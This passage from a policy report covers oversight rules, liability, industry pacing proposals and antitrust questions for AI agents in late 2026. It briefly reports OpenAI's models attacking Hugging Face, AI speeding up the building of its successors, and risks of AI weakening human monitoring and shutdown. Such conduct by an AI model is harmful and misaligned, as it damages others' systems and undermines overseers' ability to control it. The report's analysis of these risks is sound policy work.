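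Both efforts focus more on access and oversight, which firms can check, than on how far ahead an agent's goals extend. A voluntary standard can't stop a rival from dropping its limits, but it can help firms in an assurance game, because they need to agree on what keeping limits means before they can trust each other to do it. The standard has more effect if hospitals refuse to buy from suppliers that ignore it, or if courts use it to judge whether a firm took reasonable care.

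### Human oversight in the EU and a proposed ban in the US

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people stay in control of high-risk AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limitations, overrule their output and stop them. How much oversight the law requires depends on the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy.

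Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, though, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. A bank with a lending agent would need staff who could overrule the agent, but they could let most decisions pass. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked only about 14 percent of clearly dangerous commands, so the power to intervene may not achieve much. The Act does require developers to help overseers stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. The oven maker's purchasing agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

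Other articles would help with checking by requiring high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep the logs, generally for at least six months. Companies that break these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models already apply. By September 1, the European Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies for information about matters including safety and security, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.

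In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. That month, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

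A ban of this kind depends on what a system can do, not on the limits its deployer sets. If the model behind the purchasing agent had the forbidden traits, the agent would be illegal even with a $20,000 budget and a manager checking every order. If the model lacked them, the ban would let the oven maker drop every limit. A deployer couldn't escape the ban by changing the agent's settings, but a list of traits can easily cover too much or too little. According to a headline in Reason, this one would criminalize today's AI.

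### Making firms pay for harm

Liability makes a firm pay after its agent causes harm, so no inspector has to catch the missing limit first. Suppose that dropping the limits on the purchasing agent adds a 1 percent chance each quarter of $4 million in harm to people outside the firm, for example from insulation that gives off poisonous fumes. That is an average of $40,000 in harm a quarter. The table shows how paying for this harm changes the firm's gain from dropping the limits in the earlier example where its own mistakes cost it little.

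| When the firm pays for the harm | Gain from dropping limits if the rival keeps them | Gain if the rival has dropped them |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| In half the cases | −$10,000 | $10,000 |
| Always | −$30,000 | −$10,000 |
| Always, but it has only $1 million | $0 | $20,000 |

If victims always recover their losses, the firm keeps its limits whatever its rival does. If victims can prove only half the cases, the firm keeps its limits only if its rival does too. Liability, like a fine, has little effect on a firm that can't pay, and even the largest AI developers couldn't pay for a catastrophe.

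A law that required insurance for the full $4 million would deal with the firm that can't pay. The insurer would charge a firm that dropped its limits about $40,000 a quarter more, plus the insurer's own costs. Managers would then see that cost every quarter, whereas without insurance they might see only the rivals that dropped their limits without consequences.

Insurers can give a discount only for limits they can check, so insurance would reward scope limits more than horizon limits.

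Insurers also rely on accidents happening to different customers at different times. If 400 firms without limits bought this policy, about four would have an accident each quarter, and claims would average $16 million a quarter. But many of the firms might use the same model. If one flaw caused accidents at all 400 firms at once, claims would total $1.6 billion, as much as the insurer would normally pay in 25 years. The insurer might refuse to cover such events, which would leave the rarest and largest harms uninsured.

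Who is liable also matters, because only the developer controls how the model was trained. Courts already hold some deployers responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about a discount. If only deployers pay, developers will have less reason to limit a model's goals unless their customers demand it.

Some lawmakers want developers to pay for harm too. A House Democrat released a draft bill in October 2026 that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In the EU, a revised product liability law that covers software will apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. It lets people claim for injuries and some other losses without proving that the maker was careless, but they still have to prove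 that the product was defective.

### The 2026 calls for common rules

In September 2026, Amodei, the head of a leading developer, called for slower progress across the industry because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He argued that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

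The plan has three steps. Each developer would first give outside evaluators access like an employee's to examine its training methods and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. That fits the collective action view, because a company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but it would fall further behind if it slowed down alone. The evaluators would also help with the later steps by showing each developer sooner whether its rivals were keeping an agreement.

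Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026) answered in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of AI progress more generally.

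Amodei also thinks competition can spread good practices. Anthropic's new recruits often say they chose it because of a particular safety practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is one company's account of its own influence, but a developer could plausibly copy limits that attract scarce researchers. But an oven maker is unlikely to attract many buyers or employees by advertising its approval steps.

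OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published nine days after Amodei's first essay, calls for compatible national and international standards, with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. Common measurements would help rivals trust each other, because without them two developers could each believe they were the more careful one. OpenAI also lists an automated AI researcher among its goals and says it wants people to remain part of the self-improvement process. Its proposal is therefore meant to make very capable agents safer rather than to keep them narrow.

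On September 29, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord pledging internal controls and independent audits (Chen, 2026, *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*). Less than two weeks earlier, Hoffman (2026) had written in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted no part of a coordinated slowdown. Companies may accept a common rule on audits more readily than a common limit on speed, because a company that hopes to catch up gives up less by agreeing to audits.

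Britain wants governments to agree on principles as well. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. Britain will seek support for the compact when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. The compact would come closer to an oven maker's approval steps than the developers' proposals do, but governments would still have to turn its general principles into rules that someone can check.

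### Whether rivals may legally agree to hold back

Developers that agree to slow down may break US antitrust law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, 2026) explains that a joint delay in releasing models could look like an agreement to restrict output, which courts can condemn without weighing its benefits. Even when courts do weigh the benefits, public safety arguments have tended to fail. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, which is close to the argument that competition erodes limits on AI.

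In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division under the Sherman Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, would exempt some agreements, letting companies share information about certain dangers or agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI. The dangers include weapons of mass destruction, theft by hostile states, and AI that substantially weakens people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down. The last is closest to the purpose of scope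 limits.

Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, but they wouldn't need its permission. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any part of the agreement serving another purpose was insubstantial. The department could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the dangers overall.

Two details could weaken these safeguards. The bill expressly rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts in its clause on sharing information, but not in its clause on joint delays, where the main protection is the test of purpose. The notices would also be secret, so customers and smaller rivals might not learn what the companies had agreed.

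The bill would let companies agree to hold back but wouldn't punish a company that broke the agreement. Letting firms talk may be enough in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the exemption would help mainly by letting firms share evidence and notice violations sooner. The exemption probably wouldn't protect oven makers that agreed to keep approval steps for ordinary orders, since those steps mostly prevent commercial mistakes.

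Antitrust experts mostly oppose an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), reports that most of the experts it consulted thought existing law could handle real safety cooperation, but many wanted government guidance. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

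Contributors to Just Security, whose institute advised the bill's sponsors, reply that guidance from federal agencies wouldn't stop lawsuits by consumers or under state law. They point to cybersecurity, where the agencies issued reassuring guidance in 2014 but Congress still passed an exemption in 2015. But that law protected the sharing of information about attacks, which takes much less away from customers than a joint delay does.

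### What is in force

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) | In force | Automatic checks on stock orders |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Developers' duties, including safety and transparency |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Passed, but doesn't apply until December 2027 or August 2028 | Human oversight of high-risk systems |
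| Singapore's framework | Published, voluntary | Agents' powers and approval steps |
| NIST's work on agents | Under way, voluntary | Agents' identities, permissions and security |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Developers' controls and audits |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in Congress | Superintelligent AI and "precursor" systems |
| Banks and Schiff bill | Introduced in Congress | Agreements to share information or hold back |
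| Amodei's proposed legislation | Outline only | Evaluators, testing and the pace of progress |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | Principles, including human oversight |

AIP's page on the Banks and Schiff bill (2026) lists no action after the bill's introduction on July 23. Gold (2026) reported that senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill.

No measure in the table prevents an American oven maker from dropping the approval steps on its purchasing agent today. The company would still be responsible for its contracts and for at least some of the harm the agent caused. None of the measures directly limits how far ahead an agent's goals may extend, although a ban on certain models or slower development could keep some long-horizon agents off the market.

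### Whether common rules would protect large firms

Critics argue that the largest developers want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. According to Mills, Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, wrote that the calls for coordination looked like a disguised anticompetitive scheme that would let "market-dominant" labs set the industry's standards. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning a standards body, which some critics fear will exclude small companies and developers of open models.

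The cost argument is right that an audit takes a larger share of a small firm's profit. Suppose a yearly audit of AI agents costs $50,000, and oven makers earn 5 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. The audit takes 10 percent of profit at a firm with $10 million in sales, but only 1 percent at a firm with $100 million. Chen makes the same point about a developer with 40 employees, and adds that neither the White House accord nor current bills seem to adjust their requirements to a company's size.

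One reply is that rules can exempt smaller companies. Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should reduce the burden on companies that aren't working on the most advanced AI, according to Lawfare. According to Just Security, the Banks and Schiff bill would also protect small developers, which don't belong to the industry forum where large developers already share some information.

But exempting small firms could leave out the ones most likely to drop their limits, such as newcomers with little to lose. It would also leave out projects like OpenClaw, which one programmer built. Rules based on what an agent can do would avoid this gap. An agent that can spend up to $500 a month and can't contact outsiders might need no audit, while one with all three parts of the lethal trifecta would need an audit whatever the company's size. Small firms could also keep costs down by using limits that their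 banks and software vendors already enforce.

The objection is strongest when large companies write the rules themselves, because they can choose standards that suit their own products and keep the details private. A public regulator can still favor large companies, but it can consult smaller companies before setting rules and publish the rules it sets. One of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted preferred this approach, with the government setting rules in advance and granting no antitrust exemption.
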